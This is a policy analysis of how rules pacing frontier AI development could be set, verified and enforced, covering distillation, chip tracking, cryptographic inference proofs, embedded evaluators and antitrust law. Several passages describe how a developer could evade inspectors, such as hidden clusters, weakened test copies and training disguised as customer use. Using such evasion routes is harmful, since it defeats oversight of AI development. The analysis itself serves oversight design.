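A follower can advance without matching the leader's compute. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Suppose a follower already has a 100-billion-parameter model and buys 10 billion tokens of answers. The answers cost $100,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. Training on them takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰, or 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 1/200 of the compute needed to train the model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. Sixteen H100s at half speed could do it in about nine days.

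A model distilled from the leader's would not equal it, but could pick up skills that took the leader years of research. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic complained that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, and asked for tighter export controls. Chip controls are an indirect remedy because distillation itself needs very few chips. They do make it harder for the follower to train its original model and serve it to customers.

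This means that the ranking can change even under a pacing rule that freezes compute. With A fixed at 100 units and B at 25, B's models would keep improving as long as B could query A's models. A might regard this as cheating, while B might find the freeze acceptable only because of it.

Distillation also weakens one argument against slowing down alone. A follower that relies on the leader's outputs can get close to the leader but will struggle to overtake it this way, so the follower soon slows too when the leader stops. Anthropic argues that a unilateral pause mostly changes who is in front, but it also says that Chinese developers owe much of their recent progress to copying. The more those developers rely on copying, the less a pause by American developers would help them.

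A leader might license followers to train on the answers of its older models, perhaps those released at least a year earlier, if they accept a lower ceiling in return. This would help followers without advancing the frontier. The leader would have to be sure that the older models were safe to copy, since a follower could remove their safeguards during training.

### Developers and states outside the agreement

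Rules written for two leaders can severely disadvantage everyone else. A freeze at present levels would hold a new company at zero. A common growth limit of 50% a year is almost as harsh, because a company with 1 unit would need more than eleven years to reach 100. Both kinds of rule therefore need a floor, such as 25 units, below which developers may grow as they like. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its floor at 10²² FLOP.

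Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download and run. Nobody can recall a published model, so publication passes the capability on to every developer and state outside the agreement. A pacing rule would probably have to restrict publication near the frontier, and the burden would fall mostly on China. The Chinese commentary *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026) describes how Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu all published the weights of their newest models and charge a fraction of the price of American closed models of similar quality. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking. Meta also released an open-weight version of its strongest model in August.

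A ban on publishing open-weight models would remove the cheapest competition that Anthropic and OpenAI face. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made a similar point about Amodei's September essay, noting that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Chinese developers also argue that open weights help safety because defenders can inspect and adapt the models to protect their own systems. Open-weight companies could accept a delay more easily than a ban. If they could publish a model once the frontier was a year ahead of it, or once evaluators had tested what people could do with it after removing its safeguards, they would keep their business and lose only some speed.

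States outside the agreement would eventually catch up with the parties. If A and B were frozen and a third country with 5 units doubled its compute every year, it would reach A's 100 units in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues think a US pause alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both the US and China, without global enforcement, perhaps a couple of years before the next developer did. They propose attracting other states with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and using sanctions where that fails.

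Many governments would resist leaving the decision to the United States and China. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) notes the European Union's emphasis on digital sovereignty and quotes an official from the United Arab Emirates as saying the country's goal is "strategic autonomy" in cooperation with trusted partners. The Qiushi essay claims to speak for poorer countries. It cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital, and it asks for computing support and training for the rest. Scher and colleagues would give control of their treaty to a council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. This would make decisions faster but would not improve the position of poorer countries.

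A fund like the Montreal Protocol's could work here. Most countries are far from the frontier and would give up little by promising to stay below it. In exchange, they could receive compute for hospitals and schools, models in their own languages, and a vote on when the limits change. The United States and China would have a selfish reason to pay, because each country that joined would be one fewer place for developers to move to escape the limits.

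### Who should set the pace

The companies proposing limits also have the most to gain from well-chosen limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them whenever they get in its way. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and was not worried enough to delay its stock market listing. Karpf mainly objects that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself and supports only regulation that would give Anthropic an advantage. In banking, which Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators, outside supervisors have power because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf would rather see existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission act more aggressively.

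Krasodomski (2026) argues in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories.

Amodei argues that a leading company can raise standards for everyone, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a good practice it has adopted, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. On self-regulation, he calls for government requirements in both of his essays, and OpenAI's leaders also want shared rules so that careful laboratories do not fall behind.

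The charge of self-interest is easier to judge by asking whom each proposal would burden. Export controls cost Anthropic little, since it sells models and not chips, and they hold back competitors that undercut its prices. Every company would have to pay for mandatory evaluators, but the expense would be harder for a small one to bear. The waiting period for new models mainly burdens whoever is ahead, because a follower without a significantly better model would not have to wait. That counts against Karpf's claim that every proposal favours Anthropic. The sacrifice is modest, though, since a 60-day wait may set research back by only about 12 days.

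A leader's call for restraint should also be taken more seriously than a follower's, because under a common ceiling, companies that are behind gain just from the leader stopping. Musk, for example, gave up nothing by approving of Amodei's essay, because xAI was not in the lead.

Karpf is right that the companies should not make the final decision on the numbers. They know better than anyone what a given limit would do, but each one can work out which ceiling, growth rate or start date would leave it ahead. A legislature or an international body could take their evidence, hear from the followers, and then choose the terms itself. But governments have favourites too, as the export controls show. A Chinese laboratory would have no more reason to trust a ceiling chosen by the US Congress than one chosen by Anthropic.

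## How compliance could be checked

Each party to a pacing rule has to be able to check that the others are keeping it. How hard that is depends on what the rule limits. Chips take up space and use electricity, so outsiders can find many of them without a developer's help. A model's abilities show only in tests, which its developer usually runs. To check a pause, inspectors have to establish that certain work isn't happening anywhere in the company.

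| | Cap on compute | Capability threshold | Conditional pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors must observe | Where chips are and what they compute | Test results for the strongest model, released or not | Whether the forbidden work has stopped |
| Who can observe it | Chip makers, intelligence agencies, site inspectors | Evaluators with access to the model and its training records | Evaluators inside the company, its staff, site inspectors |
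| How soon a breach would show | Months before a large new data centre opens; days or weeks for a run at a monitored site | At the next independent test, possibly months later | Within days if evaluators can read the job records; otherwise when somebody talks |
| What could stay hidden | Small or unregistered clusters, better algorithms | Deliberate underperformance, a stronger model kept elsewhere | Training reported as customer use, research on a few chips |

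Nobody has yet inspected compliance with an AI agreement, so the detection times are rough judgements. They matter because a party is tempted to cheat if it expects to benefit before it is caught.

### Finding the chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s, which would make secret training very slow. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is 40% of an H100's peak, a thousand chips would reach the treaty's training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. Sixteen chips would need about five years, and someone would probably discover the training in that time.

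That protection weakens as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, then two years after signing, 16 chips would need only about 200 days to train an equally capable model. An owner could also split a large cluster into clusters small enough to be legal. Sixty sites with 16 chips each would have 960 chips, enough to reach the ceiling in a month if they could work together at full speed. Ordinary internet connections make this much slower, but in 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread across three continents. Inspectors would therefore have to check who owns each small cluster as well as its size.

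Under the treaty, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor what all of them compute. Intelligence agencies and police would find the existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one party demands to see a site it suspects. Large clusters would move into monitored facilities.

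Registering only new chips would be much easier, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Old chips can still train a dangerous model, even though fast-growing production will soon make them a small share of the total. Scher and colleagues also don't think governments could rely on owners to register chips voluntarily, because the US and Chinese governments would each assume the other was hiding some.

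There is no international register of AI chips, but makers know the serial number and first buyer of each chip, and governments could require owners to report every later sale, move or loss. Software can check some of these reports remotely. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that responds to a trusted server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. In late 2025, Nvidia announced optional software for checking a chip's location. Such software would help detect a chip moved to another continent, but a disconnected chip can't respond, so someone has to look for it in person.

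Inspectors can check a random sample of registered chips instead of every one. If a country registers a million chips, and inspectors check 300 at random and find them all in place, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are missing. But 1% of a million is 10,000 chips, which at the speed used above could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that this is enough to train a frontier model. Sampling also can't detect chips that were never registered.

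In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. The width of that range shows how little outsiders know about where chips go after their first sale.

### What the chips are doing

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,400 watts including its share of the server and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 needs about 140 megawatts. A grid operator will certainly notice that much demand, and a satellite can probably detect the cluster from its cooling equipment. Sixteen chips need only about 22 kilowatts, as much as two electric cars charging at home.

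Electricity use also gives some indication of what the chips are computing. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, and their power use rises and falls together as they stop to exchange results. Chips running inference for customers work more independently, and their load follows the time of day. Monitoring under the draft treaty starts with distinguishing training from inference.

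Much of reinforcement learning looks like customer use, but an inspector could check whether the model's answers leave the data center, as they would for customers, or stay inside for training. A company could fake customers, but it would then need false accounts and payments to match.

Inspectors could also compare the total computing work a company reports with what its chips could have done. A company with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its records account for 97% of them, the other 3% comes to 2.2 million chip-hours, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is enough for about three training runs a month at the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the ceiling were 10²⁶ FLOP, the same monthly gap would take more than two and a half years to add up to a single run of that size. Low ceilings are therefore very hard to enforce inside large companies, where even a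 small bookkeeping error can hide a violation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, because any one method can fail. The first relies on security features built into chips. The next two use separate devices, such as taps on network cables and sensors that record power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence gathering. If the layers were fully independent and each had a 30% chance of catching a breach, all six would miss it about 12% of the time. But a state that controls the site, the staff and the press can weaken several layers at once, so the chance of missing a breach would be higher.

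Chip-level checking is already partly possible. In remote attestation, an H100 chip uses a secret key built into its hardware to sign a statement about the software it is running, and a distant computer checks the signature. Remote attestation was designed to reassure customers who rent chips from a cloud company, and it is much harder to secure against an owner who can take the machine apart. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the processors that servers with this kind of protection rely on.

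Scher and colleagues consider remote attestation too immature to rely on and note that owners could refuse to update their chips' software. They would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant mechanisms could later replace some of the visits and let owners use their chips more freely for permitted work.

| Method | What it can show | State of development |
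|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers and sales records | Who first bought a chip | In use, but no shared register |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Large sites and how busy they are | In use |
| Location checks by response time | That a connected chip is in roughly the right place | Available as optional software |
| Signed statements from chips | Which software a chip is running | On sale, but weak against a determined owner |
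| Network taps and sensors for inspectors | Whether chips are training a model | Research |
| Proof that a particular model wrote a reply | That nobody swapped the model | Working prototype |
| Proof of a whole training run | How the developer made a model | Research |

### Proofs about computation

Ideally, inspectors could check a computation without seeing the model or trusting its owner. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a step toward this, a system called FlashProve, and suggests it could help verify compliance with pacing rules. A company first publishes a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint of one model's parameters. When the model answers a question, the company can produce a proof that the committed model generated the answer. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing about the parameters.

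*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports performance figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers some 16 million requests. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second, and checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary server processor. Proving an answer takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as producing it.

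No company would prove every answer, because that would take too much computation, but inspectors could demand proofs for a random sample afterwards. If a company had secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, 300 proofs would give a 95% chance of catching it. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could produce those proofs in about 47 minutes.

FlashProve could show, for example, that the model a company serves is the one evaluators tested. It can't show that the company's other chips weren't training something. To check a cap, inspectors need an account of all the company's computing work, but a proof covers only the work the company declares. FlashProve also has ordinary software risks. Pogorelec reports that its developers don't promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code agree in every detail.

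Proving how a model was trained is further off. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would collect these from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to hand over a record of the training that produced them. The inspectors would then repeat short stretches of the training to check that the record was genuine. This would take far less computation than repeating the whole run, but it needs chips whose owners can't erase the fingerprints. Those chips would have to replace or supplement the millions already in use.

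### Evaluators inside the companies

Counting chips won't reveal whether a model has crossed a capability threshold or whether a company has really stopped work on it. Embedded evaluators would have to check both. Amodei would also have them report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models.

In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's role was to attack Anthropic's newest models in tests, assess their alignment and check safeguards. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Companies that signed the White House accord have also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

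According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that access isn't enough if evaluators lack expertise or use methods that others can't repeat. Evaluators may also miss what the software around a model adds, since good tools can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

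Amodei cites banking as a precedent. Banks pay compulsory fees that fund some of their supervisors, so money from the inspected company doesn't by itself make an inspection unreliable. But a bank can't choose its supervisors, dismiss them or withhold records from them. Anthropic chose its evaluators and could end the arrangement.

The source of an evaluator's funding matters more when the company being evaluated can also choose the evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly, though it says that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so a harsh finding could damage a relationship that is valuable to both companies. METR has other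 sources of money, and reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

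Lack of authority is the most serious of these problems. METR could recruit more widely and move to another building, but only a law or a binding agreement could stop a company from ending an inspection that was going badly. Amodei wants such a law, and Anthropic has promised to publish a plan by 15 December for how governments could support inspectors' funding, access and independence.

Even supervisors with legal power may not act on what they see. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it. A pacing rule should therefore state which findings an evaluator must report, to whom and how quickly. According to Stanciuc, no standards existed as of September 2026 for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

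### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories the two agreed in advance, and it decides what belongs in them. METR is allowed to disclose that it had to remove material and whether its conclusions depended on that material. In the assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, much of the key evidence fell under these terms. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR as saying that readers therefore had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check.

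A neutral referee could settle disputes over redactions. The referee would read the redacted passage, hear why the company thinks publishing it would help competitors, and decide whether to publish it. The company would lose some control over its secrets, but readers would know that it hadn't removed the passage merely to avoid embarrassment.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk about verification because companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Rival developers could then learn from one another, scientists outside the companies could join the debate over standards, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent.

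This objection applies more to some pacing rules than to others. An auditor can show that a precise claim such as "We used less than 10²⁴ FLOP" is false. Cotra has in mind claims like "Our safeguards are sufficient", which thresholds and pauses both depend on when a developer asks to proceed. Auditors can't settle such a claim until the parties agree on what evidence would count.

### Checking a company's own measurements

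Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much an outside reader can add to a company's own account. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more.

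The difference matters because Anthropic uses a doubling as a warning level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So an outside evaluator challenged the company on a question that would decide whether a threshold applied, but the review took until 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed. If developers had agreed on loss limits 0.02 apart, OpenAI would have passed two of them in that time at its recent rate of progress.

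A loss figure is more exact than an estimate of acceleration, but outsiders can't reproduce it when a company calculates it on private code. Evaluators embedded in the company could check it. The company would give them a fingerprint of the test text before training began, so that they could detect any later substitution. Once the model was ready, they would run it on the same text and calculate the loss themselves. Running a 100-billion-parameter model over a million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or roughly eight minutes on one H100 at 40% of its peak speed.

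The calculation is easier than making sure that the tested model isn't a deliberately weakened copy. Developers close to a limit have a reason to supply one, because they want their loss to look high. The evaluators could compare the tested model's fingerprint with that of the model the company's researchers use every day. They could also run several older models on both the company's private text and code they choose themselves. If the new model looks only slightly better than the old ones on the company's text but much better on the evaluators' code, something is wrong with the test on the company's text.

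A developer's own forecasts of loss offer another check, because its engineers need accurate forecasts before they spend heavily on training. If a finished model scores much worse than forecast, either the run failed or the reported figure is false. A failed run leaves evidence that is hard to fake, such as messages from worried staff and attempts to repair the run.

A rival government may not trust the evaluators and would want a proof it could check itself. Calculating a model's loss involves the same kind of computation as producing an answer, so a system like FlashProve could in principle prove that a committed model had a certain loss on a committed text, though FlashProve doesn't do this yet. At 72 times the ordinary amount of computation, a proof covering a million tokens would take one H100 about ten hours. It wouldn't show whether the company had a better model elsewhere.

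### Openness and security

Anything that helps an inspector catch cheating may also help a thief or an enemy. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) think this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, they won't reach a deal, even when both would be better off with one.

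After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors looking for banned weapons in Iraq needed access to the organisations that protected Saddam Hussein, and American intelligence used the inspections to spy on his government. In December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of those organisations. Any government asked to open its data centres to a rival might fear that inspections would expose it to spying and attack.

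AI developers have two kinds of secret to protect. The first is the location of their data centres, since a complete register could be used as a list of targets for sabotage or missiles. The second is how they train their models. A method that triples efficiency is worth as much to a country with a million H100s as two million more of them, which would have cost over $60 billion in 2025. An inspector could memorise the essential idea behind such a method.

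Equal inspections would hurt the leader more because it has more methods worth stealing. A follower may instead fear that inspectors will find it weaker than it pretends to be, and that its rival will then bargain harder. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposed treaty.

Inspectors are also targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and that in May other attackers systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. The May attempt failed, and METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. But an organisation with staff inside several frontier developers would hold secrets from all of them, and a spy might find it easier to break into than the companies.

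One technical way to protect secrets is to have a machine examine them and report only whether the rule was kept. Nuclear scientists have built devices that measure the radiation from a warhead and show a green or red light without revealing its design. For AI, a sealed computer could read a company's training records and report whether any run exceeded the limit. Neither side fully trusts a device built by the other, because the company fears leaks and the inspectors fear false results. They can instead build several identical devices together, choose one at random to use, and let each side take another apart. A further difficulty is making sure that the company gives the device all of its training records.

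Zero-knowledge proofs, such as those FlashProve uses, need no trusted device. Where they work, they remove most of the conflict between verification and secrecy, because a rival learns only that a statement is true. So far they work only for single answers and require a lot of computation.

Inspection rules can help protect sensitive information. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state cover sensitive equipment during a challenge inspection, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. An AI treaty could similarly let a company hide its training code from an inspector who is there only to count chips. Inspectors who do see the code could agree not to work for competitors for several years. Anthropic already expects its evaluators to hold no shares in the company.

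Evaluators need to see almost everything, other parties need to know whether the rule was kept, and the public needs enough evidence to judge whether the evaluators are any good. This arrangement works fairly well between American companies that trust the same evaluator. But the Chinese government has no reason to trust METR, which is based in California and works inside Anthropic, and the US government would likewise distrust a Chinese institute. The draft treaty therefore supports separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance. That is probably unavoidable, but it makes the conflict over access most severe, because the inspectors who need to see almost everything in each country would work for that country's main rival.

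### What is hardest to see

Some frontier models are never released to the public, so judging a developer by its releases would miss them, even though they may already be helping to build their successors. Brinsa notes that for these models METR could use the date on which most Anthropic employees got access. A rule like Amodei's waiting period requires that date, and evaluators who use the same tools as the staff can confirm it. A model known only to a small team is harder to find, but training and running it would still use chips. Evaluators could therefore look for a gap between the computing the company reports and what its chips could have done. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider also has records, which the company can't edit.

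Research on algorithms leaves far less evidence to find. A new method may begin as a few pages of notes and some small experiments, none of them near any limit. Inspectors would usually discover it only after a model turned out to be much better than its training compute could explain. Until then, they would depend on people to report it. If each person who knew about a forbidden project had a 1% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others, a project known to 100 people would have a 63% chance of exposure within a year, while one known to 10 people would have less than a 10% chance. As AI agents take over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report it.

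A secret state project poses these problems too, and the government running it is determined to hide it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors. Western governments had suspicions, but learned the programme's scale only when one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In a police state, the chance that any one person will talk is evidently much less than 1% a year.

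A secret AI project would still need hardware. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably didn't exist yet, but that governments might build them once they understood how AI could increase their power. A cluster of ten thousand H100 chips would need about 14 megawatts and would have cost about $300 million. Many governments could afford one and conceal it inside a military base or a steelworks. A cluster of a million would need about 1,400 megawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding the larger project during construction. They might never find the smaller one, which becomes more dangerous every year as algorithms improve.

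## What makes a breach costly

Inspectors can catch a cheat, but someone still has to punish it. If the cheat keeps whatever it gained, a penalty deters it only when

q × r × F > G

Here G is the gain from the breach, q is the chance that others discover it, r is the chance that they then punish it, and F is the size of the penalty. Suppose a head start is worth $10 billion and inspectors catch half of all breaches. If the government would impose a $50 billion fine for 30% of the breaches caught, a breach would cost the cheat $7.5 billion on average, which is less than the head start is worth. A $30 billion fine imposed for 80% of them would cost $12 billion on average, which is enough to outweigh the gain.

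| Source of force | Who punishes | With what | Would they want to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Customers, staff, investors | Lost business and reputation | Seldom, if rivals are no better |
| Contract between companies | The other companies, through a court or arbitrator | Damages or a forfeited deposit | Yes, but the contract may be illegal |
| National law | Regulators and courts | Fines, blocked models | Less so if the company is a national champion |
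| Treaty | Other member states | Sanctions, loss of chips, an end to their own restraint | Only if they can bear the cost themselves |
| Threat by a rival state | The rival | Sabotage or attack | Perhaps, if it fears losing everything |

The possible penalties grow from the top of the table to the bottom, but the chance that anyone will impose them does not.

### Public promises and the White House accord

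In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the only penalty was some criticism. Seven months later, the company was preparing a stock market listing that could value it at more than $2 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A call for others to slow down binds a company even less. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) contrasts the doubling of Anthropic's pace with Amodei's essays. The contrast is embarrassing, but Amodei had not promised that Anthropic would slow down alone.

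The law can make a promise partly enforceable. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. But a company can rewrite its framework, and a $1 million fine is less than a millionth of the $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly seeking to raise money in September.

On 29 September 2026 six companies made a joint promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Super intelligence is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Trump signed it too. Under the accord, companies that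 train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

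The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new legal duties, though it allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks the accord. Companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

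| What a pacing rule needs | What the accord provides |
|---|---|
| A limit on capability, compute or speed | None |
| A trigger, and a condition for moving on | A duty to fix problems that the checks reveal |
| A judge | A committee of each company's own board |
| A way for the parties to check on one another | An outside auditor for each company |
| A cost of breach | None |

The accord is a safety standard, and a company could satisfy all four of its layers while advancing as fast as it liked. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", Basu writes, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. The administration seemed satisfied with the accord as it stood. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils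 ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The fourth layer may have more legal force than Trump intended. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who ignore serious warnings. Boeing's directors settled such a case for $237.5 million in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes. A board committee that ignored an auditor's warning would be easier to sue than one that never received it. But these suits seldom succeed, and they concern harm to the company, so shareholders would have no grounds to sue over a breach that made them richer.

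Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang signed the accord, sells chips to most of the other signatories. It could impose a real penalty by refusing to supply a company that broke the rules, but the accord does not call for this.

### Contracts between companies

Developers could sign a contract that makes each of them liable to the others for a breach. The others would have a financial incentive to enforce it, but they would have to prove their losses, which is hard when the loss comes from falling behind in a race. The contract could set a penalty in advance, but American courts generally refuse to enforce one that is far larger than any plausible loss.

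A deposit would avoid some of this difficulty. Each developer could place $20 billion with a bank and lose it if an arbitrator found a breach. The forfeited money should go to safety research, because the other developers could profit from false accusations if they received it. Since the arbitrator has little to lose by ruling against anyone, r would be close to 1, and with a 50% chance of discovery the deposit would offset a gain of up to $10 billion. A developer that expected to gain $100 billion would need to deposit $200 billion, which is probably more than any company could spare.

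Such a contract would do its signatories one great disservice, which is to prove that they had an agreement.

### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal "per se", meaning the court does not ask why the companies made them. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause could easily count as such an agreement, since rival companies would be promising one another to hold back their products.

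The features that make a pause work also increase the participants' legal risk. Plaintiffs have to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were, and commitments, duties to notify, inspections and penalties for defection would prove both. Participants would be safer in court with a vague understanding, but it would be nearly useless as a pacing rule.

Felstead thinks the shared-auditor version of the coordinated pausing scheme is easier to defend because the developers make no direct promises to one another. But one developer's failed test would still reduce another's output, and a court might judge the scheme by that effect rather than by its formal terms.

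Safety may not be an acceptable defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition produces better results. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who weren't customers. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it long before any court decided.

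Companies that keep a pacing agreement would have reason to worry about US antitrust suits, because successful plaintiffs collect three times their losses and can collect the full award from any one of the companies. Suppose 10 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a jury decides that a year-long slowdown made the service worth $2 a month less. The subscribers' loss is $240 million, and the award is $720 million. Companies could therefore owe large sums for keeping an agreement, while nothing currently makes it expensive to break one.

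The first such case came before any agreement. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported in September that plaintiffs accused the four companies of harming paying subscribers by coordinating to slow AI development. Similar behaviour alone does not prove an agreement, and companies may lobby the government together for regulation, so several essays calling for a slowdown should not be enough to establish liability. Anthropic's offer to slow down if others verifiably do the same is legally riskier, because a rival that publicly accepted it would have gone some way towards making a deal.

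### Guidance, exemptions and cartels

Some joint work already carries fairly low antitrust risk. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests. For instance, a 1984 law spares joint research ventures from triple damages if they notify the government. But it generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, as a pause would.

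The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved, as manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies did during the Covid-19 pandemic. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. This might suit a pause well, but the administration would have to be willing to approve the agreement.

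Felstead wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. The agencies have opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked them to cover AI safety. The inquiry had apparently not produced an answer on pauses by mid-November, when antitrust experts were still asking for one in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those experts opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help, perhaps through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a particular plan. However, such letters do not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing.

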